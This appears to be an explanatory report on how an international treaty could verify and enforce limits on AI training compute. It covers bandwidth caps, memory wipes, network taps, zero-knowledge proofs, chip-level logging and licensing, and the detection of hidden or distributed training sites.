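Ordinary text traffic probably comes to a few megabytes a second per rack, so a limit of 10 megabytes a second might leave most customers unaffected, though services that produce video would need more. When a model with a trillion parameters is trained, one full set of corrections to the parameters takes up about a terabyte, at one byte per parameter. Sending it at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

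Developers can reduce this delay with training methods that compress the corrections and exchange them less often. A rough extrapolation from one 72-billion-parameter model suggests that, with these methods, the speed limit would slow training only about tenfold. But that model was trained on 20 groups of machines, and nobody knows how well the methods work with thousands of groups. The limit's main advantage is that inspectors can check it by looking at cables and meters, without learning anything about the owner's models.

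Regularly wiping the machines' memory would make a bandwidth limit more effective. Low-communication training lets each rack build up changes to the model before sharing them, and regular wipes would destroy those changes. To prove a wipe, the owner fills all of the memory with numbers the verifier specifies. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them or fetch them from another machine. If the answers are correct and on time, the memory has almost no room for anything else.

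*Memory Wipes*, a report by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes tests on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and on Nvidia H200 chips. On the Pi, the firm wiped more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes of working memory and the attached drive. For larger systems, the slowest part was writing to disk. One 1-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill because its write speed fell from an advertised 4,000 megabytes a second to an average of around 170.

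Amodo's often-repeated figure of 24 hours is an extrapolation from that result to the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200, a newer Nvidia system. Amodo estimates that wiping one GB200 tray without the disks would take 43 minutes, a figure also scaled up from smaller tests. The numbers used to fill the memory have to be slow to recalculate, and the first method produced about 2,000 intermediate values for every one it stored. At that rate, filling roughly 140 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks made the process much faster.

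A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of a machine's working time, and a 24-hour wipe once a week would take up 14%. Keeping the disks outside the monitored racks would avoid most of the delay. However, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping every few minutes, as one of several measures that could probably gain at least a year. Amodo's method would have to become far faster for this. The paper also considers reruns that leave less than 0.01% of outgoing traffic available for hidden messages. If the hidden messages were false outputs, confirming that level with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean samples.

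### The 2026 pilots

In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo was then building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. The pilot would be small but would test the recording and the reruns together on real AI hardware.

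The startup Lucid Computing was already running a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the verification methods there, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. These attacks may be more informative than a successful demonstration, since a treaty would have to withstand people trying to defeat it.

Cankaya's complete system exists only as a design. Taps already work at stock exchanges, and existing hardware can calculate hashes very quickly, but no one has built a device that removes hidden signals from traffic using only fixed circuits, as the design probably requires. Cankaya's target is for the whole installation to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The cost estimate for the taps depends on how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data center, which Cankaya lists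 as an open question.

Harack and colleagues describe a similar system, with purpose-built devices in each data center and a separate data center, verified by both sides, that would run the sensitive checks. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government help build a fully verifiable data center and fund verification research through DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Researchers could use it to test the cost and security estimates at a larger scale than a single rack allows.

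### Protecting secrets without weakening the proof

The hashes from a network tap reveal almost nothing about the traffic, but the computers that rerun the work must hold the model's parameters, its code and real customers' messages. The verifier wants to control those computers so that the owner can't fake the result. The owner worries that computers under the verifier's control might leak that data.

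| Who runs the check | What the verifier can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier, on its own computer | which program ran and whether it gave the recorded output | the computer could leak secrets |
| The owner, on its own computer | whether each task stays within limits on its input, output and compute | the verifier can't read the program |
| The owner, with a zero-knowledge proof | whether a committed model gave the recorded output | each proof takes a lot of computing |

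A slow leak threatens small secrets more than large ones. Cankaya thinks physical barriers and jamming could reduce hidden signals from a data center to below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but stealing a megabyte of text describing the company's best training methods would take just over two hours. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter protection for the room where the reruns happen, where even a few bits could matter. That room may need only about three racks, which makes stricter protection more practical.

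A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a verifier's computer in that room. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the private data behind it. The owner could prove that a registered model had produced a particular answer while keeping the model, the question and the answer secret. However, existing methods usually reveal the model's general structure, such as its number of layers.

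The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computing. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter per token and 40% utilization, the pass itself should take about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long. Proving every answer would therefore be impractical, but a verifier needs proofs for only a sample of answers. Cankaya calculates how much computing this sampling would take for 200,000 chips that handle 17 billion requests a day with a model of that size.

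| Chips set aside for proofs | Share of all chips | Proofs per day | False share that a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | about 1,100 | above 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 11,000 | above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | about 108,000 | above 0.0028% |

With 100 chips, a day on which every sampled proof passed could still include up to 4.8 million false answers, although each would be small. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects the same number of proofs to need about ten times as many chips. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the models zkLLM has handled, and the measured pass was short compared with many requests today. These figures suggest that sampled proofs need a tolerable amount of compute for inference, and that the usual objection that they need too much is overstated. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for a frontier training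 run.

Two other problems may take longer to solve than the cost. First, zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so a proof that reproduces a chip's exact output must also imitate its rounding, which Cankaya describes as an open problem. Second, the software that produces and checks the proofs can contain mistakes. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that an AI auditor found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a zero-knowledge system, that could have let a dishonest user prove certain false statements. The core proving system was sound and the developers have fixed the library, but a treaty body would need to look for such flaws before it relied on the proofs.

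## What could chips themselves report or refuse to do?

Unlike network taps and power meters, a mechanism inside a chip would stay with it if someone moved the chip out of a monitored building. Some proposed mechanisms would only report what the chip had done, while others would stop it from doing certain work, or any work at all.

### Saving snapshots of a model in training

The idea comes largely from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). During training, each chip stores and repeatedly updates some of the model's parameters in its memory. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) freezes the chip at random moments, copies those parameters to the owner's storage and calculates a hash of the copy. The chip either keeps the hash or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The moments are random so that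 the owner can't load harmless parameters just before each copy.

Inspectors would later pick chips at random and read the hashes. For each one, the owner would have to produce the matching copy and a record of the training that led to it, including the data, settings and earlier versions of the model. Rerunning parts of the training on computers both sides trust should show whether the record is genuine. Shavit thinks it would plausibly be very difficult to make a false record that leads to the exact numbers the chip had saved.

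Each chip would save a copy about once every ten days. A three-day run on 10,000 chips would therefore leave about 3,000 copies, so an owner couldn't hide the run by tampering with just a few chips.

Shavit estimated that checking about 232,000 chips a year would give inspectors a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For 20 million H100s and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the same formula gives about 1.5 million checks a year and 1,500 inspectors. Even with that many checks, the 90% chance applies only to runs that reach twice the ceiling, because a copy saved before a run passes the ceiling isn't evidence of a violation.

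Since 2023, the world's stock of AI chips has grown roughly tenfold, and designers have become more interested in chips that count every operation or block forbidden work. Two problems Shavit identified remain. First, AI chips also run climate models and other simulations, and the firmware cannot reliably detect training, so some chips would need an exemption. Second, nobody has a practical, provably secure method for checking the training record of a frontier model.

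### Proving which software a chip is running

Inspectors also need to know that the logging firmware was running. With secure boot, a chip starts only firmware with a valid signature, usually the manufacturer's. With remote attestation, the chip can show a verifier which software it started. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it along with a hash of its software, using a private key built in at the factory. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

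The H100 already has both features, because cloud customers want assurance that nobody can read or alter their work. Nvidia has also used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips, so controlling how customers use a chip after they buy it isn't new.

Attestation identifies a program but not how long it ran, and the same training code can perform 10^23 or 10^25 operations. It is also hard to apply to frontier training runs, which use thousands of chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that the protected mode on existing AI chips didn't yet cover jobs spread across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

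These features are also designed on the assumption that an attacker doesn't control the building. Ansari considers attestation on existing commercial chips a near-term option, but thinks a version that could withstand a government with physical access still needs research.

### Counting operations

The H100 has counters that track its operations, memory use and traffic to other chips. Engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so a determined owner could probably falsify the readings. The counters could still help a cooperative company support the compute figure it reports to a regulator.

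Even an accurate counter on each chip wouldn't be enough to enforce a ceiling. At 40% utilization, one H100 would need about 79 years to perform 10^24 operations, so no single counter would show a violation. The verifier also has to know which chips were used to train the same model.

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A second, simpler computer called a guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything else, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Whenever the chip passed on an intermediate result, the guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt for the operations used to produce it. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3, 4 and 5 × 10^23 operations to one model. Each group is below a ceiling of 10^24, but the receipts add up to 1.2 × 10^24, which is above it.

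The processors could combine the receipts into a single statement, such as "this model used less than 10^24 FLOP", without revealing the exact figure or anything about the design. Receipts for all of a data center's work could also show that it had no capacity left over for a forbidden run.

The receipts must record each piece of work only once, and they must include computation that enters disguised as data. For example, a developer could do part of the work elsewhere and bring in the result as "training data". Petrie and colleagues think this is probably solvable. Ansari points out that the published designs don't say how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

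### Licenses, link limits and shutdown

A chip could also be designed to stop working unless it has a valid license. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes offline licensing, in which the chip checks a signed license without contacting anyone. The license has an expiry date and a budget in a unit the hardware can measure, such as operations or running time.

A low ceiling on compute would require short licenses. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that must install an update every three months or stop working. With three-month licenses, someone who diverted 10,000 H100s just after a renewal could perform about 30 times 10^24 FLOP before the licenses expired. To keep those chips below 10^24 in total, each chip's license could allow only 10^20 operations, less than three days' work. Licenses that short would make every data center depend on the licensing authority, and a brief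 failure there could stop lawful work around the world.

Ansari describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which a chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would still reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

A stricter design by Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling some essential logic and checking licenses independently. A circuit would stop its part of the chip when its allowance ran out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat a large number of them, but Ansari suspects they are too small to include good protection against attackers who extract secrets by measuring power use.

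With either design, an authority could shut chips down remotely by not renewing their licenses. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a complete shutdown also stops unrelated work on the same system, and proposes slowing AI work by degrees instead. It mainly addresses a dangerous AI model inside the data center, not a state that breaks a treaty. Slower chips would only delay a forbidden training run, though the delay could give other countries time to respond.

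Chips could also refuse fast connections to chips outside an approved group. One proposal would limit those outside links to 1 gigabyte a second, but that might not be strict enough. Sending a full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model over one such link would take about 17 minutes, and INTELLECT-1, a model trained across distant sites, needed an exchange only once every 38 minutes. Training with such infrequent exchanges is unproven for frontier models, but it makes link limits a weaker barrier than they once seemed.

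### What is ready

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level because their easy and secure versions differ in readiness. The table lists the mechanisms most relevant to compute limits.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | cloud records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term (needs engineering, but no basic research) | chip registries, customer identification, software location checks, attestation on commercial chips |
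| Needs research (plausible, but no working prototype) | operation counting, proof of training, guarantee processors, hardware-enforced licenses, off-switches |
| Speculative | link limits built into chips, training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

The mechanisms that are ready or nearly ready mostly let a regulator see who has chips and who is renting them, which is more useful for reporting than for enforcing a ceiling. The main exception is physical inspection, which can be used now and is central to a treaty.

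Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, a small fraction of the millions in use. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing would have to use the software. The announcement doesn't mention counting operations or blocking training. In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had deployed the software against smuggling but that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

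### Chips already in use

A finished mechanism would at first exist only in new chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by 4 years for the new chips to spread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also predicts that older chips would stay in use for a long transition period, though their share of the total would fall.

That share could fall quickly if every new chip had the mechanism from some date on, even if nobody retired an old one. Under those assumptions, the table compares a world stock that keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of sales, with one in which annual sales stay at their last level.

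| Years after the first equipped chips | Old chips' share if growth continues | Old chips' share if sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 45% |
| 3 | 6% | 36% |
| 4 | 3% | 29% |

For a reporting trigger, 3% is probably good enough, because the largest developers would mostly be using newer chips. Enforcing a ceiling depends on the number of old chips, which doesn't fall in this example. If development of the mechanism started now and took only 18 months, and growth continued at the same pace, about 200 million H100-equivalents without it would exist by mid-2028. Someone evading the ceiling would need only a few thousand of them. A treaty that restricted chip production to slow AI development would also slow the replacement of old chips.

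Adding a device to existing chips could shorten the wait. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider changing only the firmware and software. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. This could work in a declared data center, but the owner of a hidden one wouldn't install it.

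Waiting is also risky, because governments can require these features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari suggests this leverage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are rough, but if development takes as long as the longest estimate, there would be little time to spare even in the optimistic case.

### Can one side trust the other's chips?

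American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so a treaty that relied on chip mechanisms would require China to trust American hardware. China might fear that the chips had a back door that could leak data or disable them, or that American developers had firmware that secretly skipped the logging. Shavit raised the second risk in 2023, warning that a chipmaker and a chip owner could collude. If China builds these mechanisms into its own chips, the United States will have the same worries about them.

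Petrie and colleagues reply that the guarantee processor's design should be open for both sides to examine, and they suggest starting from existing open-source security chips. An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so they would also have experts take apart random samples and compare them with the plans, and have both sides monitor production. Since a back door added at the factory would probably be in every chip, a small sample could be enough if the experts knew how to recognize the back door. Cankaya's doubt that even an electron microscope would reveal a well-hidden flaw applies here too, though perhaps less to a simple guarantee processor than to an AI chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording traffic outside the chips, which avoids this problem, but the equipment can't monitor a chip after it leaves the building.

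An owner could also attack the chip after delivery. In the flexHEG design, opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and could blow tiny fuses, permanently disabling the chip. A government laboratory might still get in, for example by using an ion beam to alter the circuits. Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible, and that it is enough for each attack to leave traces an inspector can find. This is less reassuring under a low compute ceiling, since 1,000 altered H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month.

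### Who would hold the off-switch?

Whoever holds the key that signs licenses controls every chip that needs a license. A government with the key could use it to pressure an ally, favor its own companies or punish critics, so countries that import chips have good reason to object.

One reply is to require signatures from several governments. This works well for approving a large training run, since no country could authorize its own violation. For routine license renewals, though, requiring every government to sign would let any one of them shut off chips by refusing. A majority rule would avoid this, but a country in the minority could still lose the use of its chips.

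Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting what a chip loses when its license expires. It might fall back to a basic set of rules that still allowed small clusters, or some kinds of work might always be permitted. The system that disables a chip after tampering would also be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a version that only verifies. The chip would produce receipts and the owner would decide whether to share them, although a treaty could require the owner to do so. They say this would give governments no new coercive power. The verification-only version would suit a reporting trigger well, and it could also support a ceiling if the parties were prepared to respond to violations themselves.

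In the researcher David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEGs, chips would enforce agreed rules entirely on their own, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and governments wouldn't trust an untested device without occasional inspections. Inspectors need a list of owners and locations, which removes much of the privacy the idea was meant to protect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats international trust in the devices as a separate requirement that the technology can't meet by itself.

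Chipmakers also have commercial objections. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other companies, called the location-tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

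The industry's objection that chip controls aren't feasible may be the weaker part of its case, at least for location tracking. An off-switch could do more commercial damage, because foreign customers might avoid chips that another government can disable. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which overly strict rules speed up a rival's own chip industry, and mandatory off-switches could have the same effect. Attestation is easier to sell, since many customers already want it to protect their data and models. Companies are therefore likely to develop the reporting features for their own reasons, while off-switches will probably require government mandates.

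## How large a hidden violation could go undetected?

Network taps, power meters and modified chips work only where someone has installed them, so a country that hides its chips avoids all three. The smallest hidden site that other countries could find therefore limits how low a compute ceiling can be set.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three problems:

- stopping chips in monitored facilities from doing forbidden work;
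- making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored facility;
- finding existing chips that their owners have hidden.

If everything else fails, authorities can solve the first two problems crudely, by cutting the power to a monitored data center and halting production at the few factories that make advanced chips. A lower threshold would make these measures more burdensome, because more owners could break the rules and a smaller theft would be enough, but they would still work. However, authorities can't cut the power to a data center they don't know about, and a lower threshold means searching for smaller buildings among many more candidates. That is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

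If monitors track all new chips, the hidden stock can't grow once the agreement starts, and it should shrink as chips wear out. The main danger is that a country hides chips before it starts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that two of the four plans that set a ceiling, Al Ramiah and colleagues' and Aguirre's, include no method for finding hidden sites.

### What a site looks like from above

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. It classes some of these, such as satellites, as national technical means, which a state can use with little or no access to the country it suspects.

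Ten thousand H100s and their servers draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site this size needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, even though the building might cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers next to a small building therefore looks unusual in a satellite image.

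A site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-meter container, and its outdoor cooling units look like ordinary commercial air conditioning.

The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts comes from one test of a data center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range, which is equivalent to roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s. Four misses don't prove that small sites can't be detected, because a classifier that could find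 half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

The limit also depends on power, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Ten megawatts would run about 12,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2.

Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than knowing which image to examine. Epoch AI warns that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems but captured only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's data center catalog concentrates on sites large and visible enough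 to confirm from public sources. An intelligence agency could search a whole country more systematically than volunteers or a small research group.

### How many buildings would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could also search electricity records, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings don't. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. That range probably leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites, but inspectors could still visit that many buildings. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, so the number above 1 megawatt is between the two counts.

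These counts include only buildings already known as data centers. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. A utility notices a 10-megawatt load but can't tell from its size whether the customer is training AI. A hidden 100-kilowatt site would blend in with millions of ordinary American businesses.

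Obtaining electricity records also requires the cooperation of utilities, which a government hiding a site would control. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records at all. Combining the records with satellite images should still help, since a building that looks ordinary from above may use an unusual amount of electricity.

Other methods are more useful for checking a suspicion than for searching. Aircraft can capture finer detail than satellites, but only of the outside of a building, and a country can close its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place them near the site. Signals intelligence may yield little, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the data center.

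All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is hiding, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. As a rough upper bound, they estimate that about a million of the world's chips would remain unaccounted for after a serious effort to trace their owners. They say active concealment is under-investigated, so these figures are very uncertain.

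### What a hidden site could train

The formula for training compute converts these sizes into training times. The table assumes 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, with every chip training one model without interruption. The power column assumes about a kilowatt per chip.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
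| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 50 years | over 100 years | over 100 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years | over 100 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. It could exceed a ceiling of 10^26 in under a year but would need about eight years to exceed one of 10^27. With 100,000 chips, it could exceed either within a year. A faster 8-bit number format could roughly halve these times. This is partly why, in the estimate behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 16 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in two years rather than five. Breakdowns and failed experiments would lengthen all these times.

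Nobody is likely to train one model for eight years. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting. If hardware, software and budgets all improve quickly, a developer who waits and then trains on better equipment will overtake one who started too early. The limit is:

longest useful run in years = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

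The limit is 1 divided by the sum of the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, it is about four and a half months. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware efficiency, 50% in software efficiency and 3% in spending. As continuous rates, these give a limit of 1 / (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03), or about two years.

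A two-year training run would need about 40 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP, 400 to reach 10^25, 4,000 to reach 10^26 and 40,000 to reach 10^27. To enforce a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would have to find sites of about 40 megawatts, well above the size at which Clymer's classifier could recognize them. A ceiling of 10^26 would require finding sites of about 4 megawatts, in the range where the classifier had no test cases. A ceiling of 10^24 would require finding sites of about 40 kilowatts, less than half the load of the container-sized site.

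A high ceiling is much easier to enforce than a low one, but it isn't secure against a determined state. Forty thousand chips is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say a state might be able to conceal.

### Why the sites get smaller

Algorithmic progress shrinks the sites that inspectors have to find. Suppose a ceiling starts at 10^26 FLOP and the parties lower it each year to keep blocking the same capabilities. If the compute needed for those capabilities falls threefold a year, the ceiling has to be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. The smallest site that could exceed it in two years would then have about 150 chips, down from 4,000. With the slower software progress that Rahman assumes under a treaty, the site would have about 1,200 chips, still too few for satellites to find it reliably.

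Developers can also divide a training run among several small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their updates. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, used simulations to test whether a developer could exceed compute thresholds this way while keeping every site below the 16-chip registration limit in the treaty draft.

In the simulation, a developer could hide a training run of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP by spreading it across many small sites. Over two years, the necessary hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The cost rises much faster than the compute because combining updates from many sites becomes less efficient. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is ideal. At 10^26 FLOP, the resulting model is only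 as good as one trained in a single place with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, though at 10^24 there is almost no such loss.

These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest published run that used this family of methods reached 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest of the three thresholds. The simulation's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with much smaller models and at most 16 copies. Rahman is confident that distributed runs can cross the thresholds but considers the exact figures above 10^26 very uncertain.

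Rahman also says that six-month runs would far exceed the thresholds. But the cheapest arrangements in the study take about two years to reach their targets, so a six-month run would need three or four times as much hardware.

Evasion through distributed training is a bigger problem for a ceiling than for a reporting trigger. The simulation suggests that a company could evade the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by distributing its training run, but this would roughly triple the run's cost and spare the company only the duties that come with reporting. Rahman agrees that the extra cost is currently unattractive. But a state that wants a forbidden model has no legal way to train it, so it may be willing to pay the extra cost.

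### Countermeasures to distributed training

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and against states.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low | very low |
| Registration of sites with a lot of memory | medium | medium | low |
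| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |
| Limits on internet speed | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. None of the six rates "high" against a state, the kind of violator a treaty most needs to deter. The ratings are one researcher's judgment.

A chip registry is particularly useful for detecting distributed runs because they need more chips than runs in one place, and buying more chips leaves more records. It works less well when developers use older chips that were never registered, which they can combine with other types of chips in one run.

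The memory rule closes a gap in the original treaty draft, which based registration only on a cluster's speed. A site could stay below the limit and still hold a fairly large model if its chips had a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced an amendment that also requires registration above 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. That article and Rahman's study, published a month later, both estimate that the rule would force a violator to run about five times as many sites. The article estimates that the rule would nearly double the cost, while the study estimates an increase of about 50% for a 10^25 FLOP model.

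Short-notice inspections of suspected sites, called challenge inspections, could expose a whole network if evidence at one site leads inspectors to the others. But some distributed training methods keep working when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time.

MIRI thinks these measures would make a distributed run highly unlikely to stay secret, partly because the run would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit them all. That seems too optimistic for a low compute ceiling. The largest arrangement in Rahman's study has fewer than 5,000 sites, and the one that reaches 10^24 FLOP has only two. Finding those two sites would probably depend on a lucky tip or a good registry.

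### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Whistleblowers could reveal a site that looks like any other building. Their chance of doing so depends on how many people know about the project and how long it lasts. If each person has a probability q of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^(people × years)

Suppose 50 people know what a hidden site with 10,000 chips is for, and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. Over the 290 days the site needs to reach 10^26 FLOP, the chance of a report is about 33%. Over the 7.9 years it needs to reach 10^27, the chance is 98%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1% per year, the chances of a report fall to 4% and 33%. The reporting rates are invented, but they show why a higher compute ceiling gives whistleblowers more time and why a repressive state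 has less to fear from them.

Rewards could make reports more likely. Rahman suggests a program for unauthorized training runs modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program for financial crimes, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. A program for training runs can start without new hardware, but one country's program can't easily protect an engineer who works on another government's secret project.

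Inspectors could also interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to progress. Inspectors would have reason to investigate if several of those people left their jobs and stopped publishing. This method becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research, and a hidden project that only repeated a known training run wouldn't need the best researchers.

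Financial and trade records are another source of evidence. Rahman thinks it is easy to detect purchases of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars by private companies in a market economy. A purchase of $1.6 million, enough for a distributed run of 10^24 FLOP, would attract much less attention.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group that investigates illicit networks, used such records to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That money would buy roughly 400 H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The records helped C4ADS identify routes and buyers, but they are a poor guide to how many chips someone has hidden. Intelligence agencies can also use informants and intercepted messages,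 but public sources can't show how much more they would find.

### Estimates of a secret project's compute

The most detailed public estimates of covert compute accompany AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues for the AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, but the team tried to estimate realistically how much compute China could hide.

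The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, that both the diversion and the American effort to stop it are competent, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence. Under those conditions, the estimate is, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million in the scenario at the start of 2029. The median estimate at one point was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project, and one branch of the scenario uses about 500,000.

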